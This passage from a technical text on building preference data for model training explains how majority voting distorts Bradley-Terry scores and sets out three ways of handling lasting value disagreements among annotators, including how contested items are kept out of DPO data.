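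Replacing individual labels with a majority vote loses information. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one, the Bradley-Terry model represents this with a score difference of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. After a majority vote, every label favours the short answer, and training pushes the difference as high as it can. Keeping the individual labels avoids this false certainty, but a model trained on them will still tend to give short answers to everyone, including the 40% who want detail.

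Sencar and colleagues describe three ways to deal with lasting differences in values, and each changes what annotators have to do:

- The model can present several reasonable views in one answer. If no generator writes such an answer, a person has to.
- The user can state which perspective the model should take. Annotators then label each pair separately for each perspective, and the prompt has to include the one that applies.
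- The developer can choose one framework or community for the model to serve. Annotators then need to know that framework well, and their labels do not represent people outside it.

Sencar and colleagues took the last approach, but their framework still requires answers to acknowledge recognised scholarly disagreement. They left out a few items on which reviewers could not agree. Many of these had several plausible interpretations, so the model received no examples of how to handle some of the hardest questions. A builder can exclude such items from the DPO data but store them with every individual label and reason, in case a writer later produces an answer that both sides accept.
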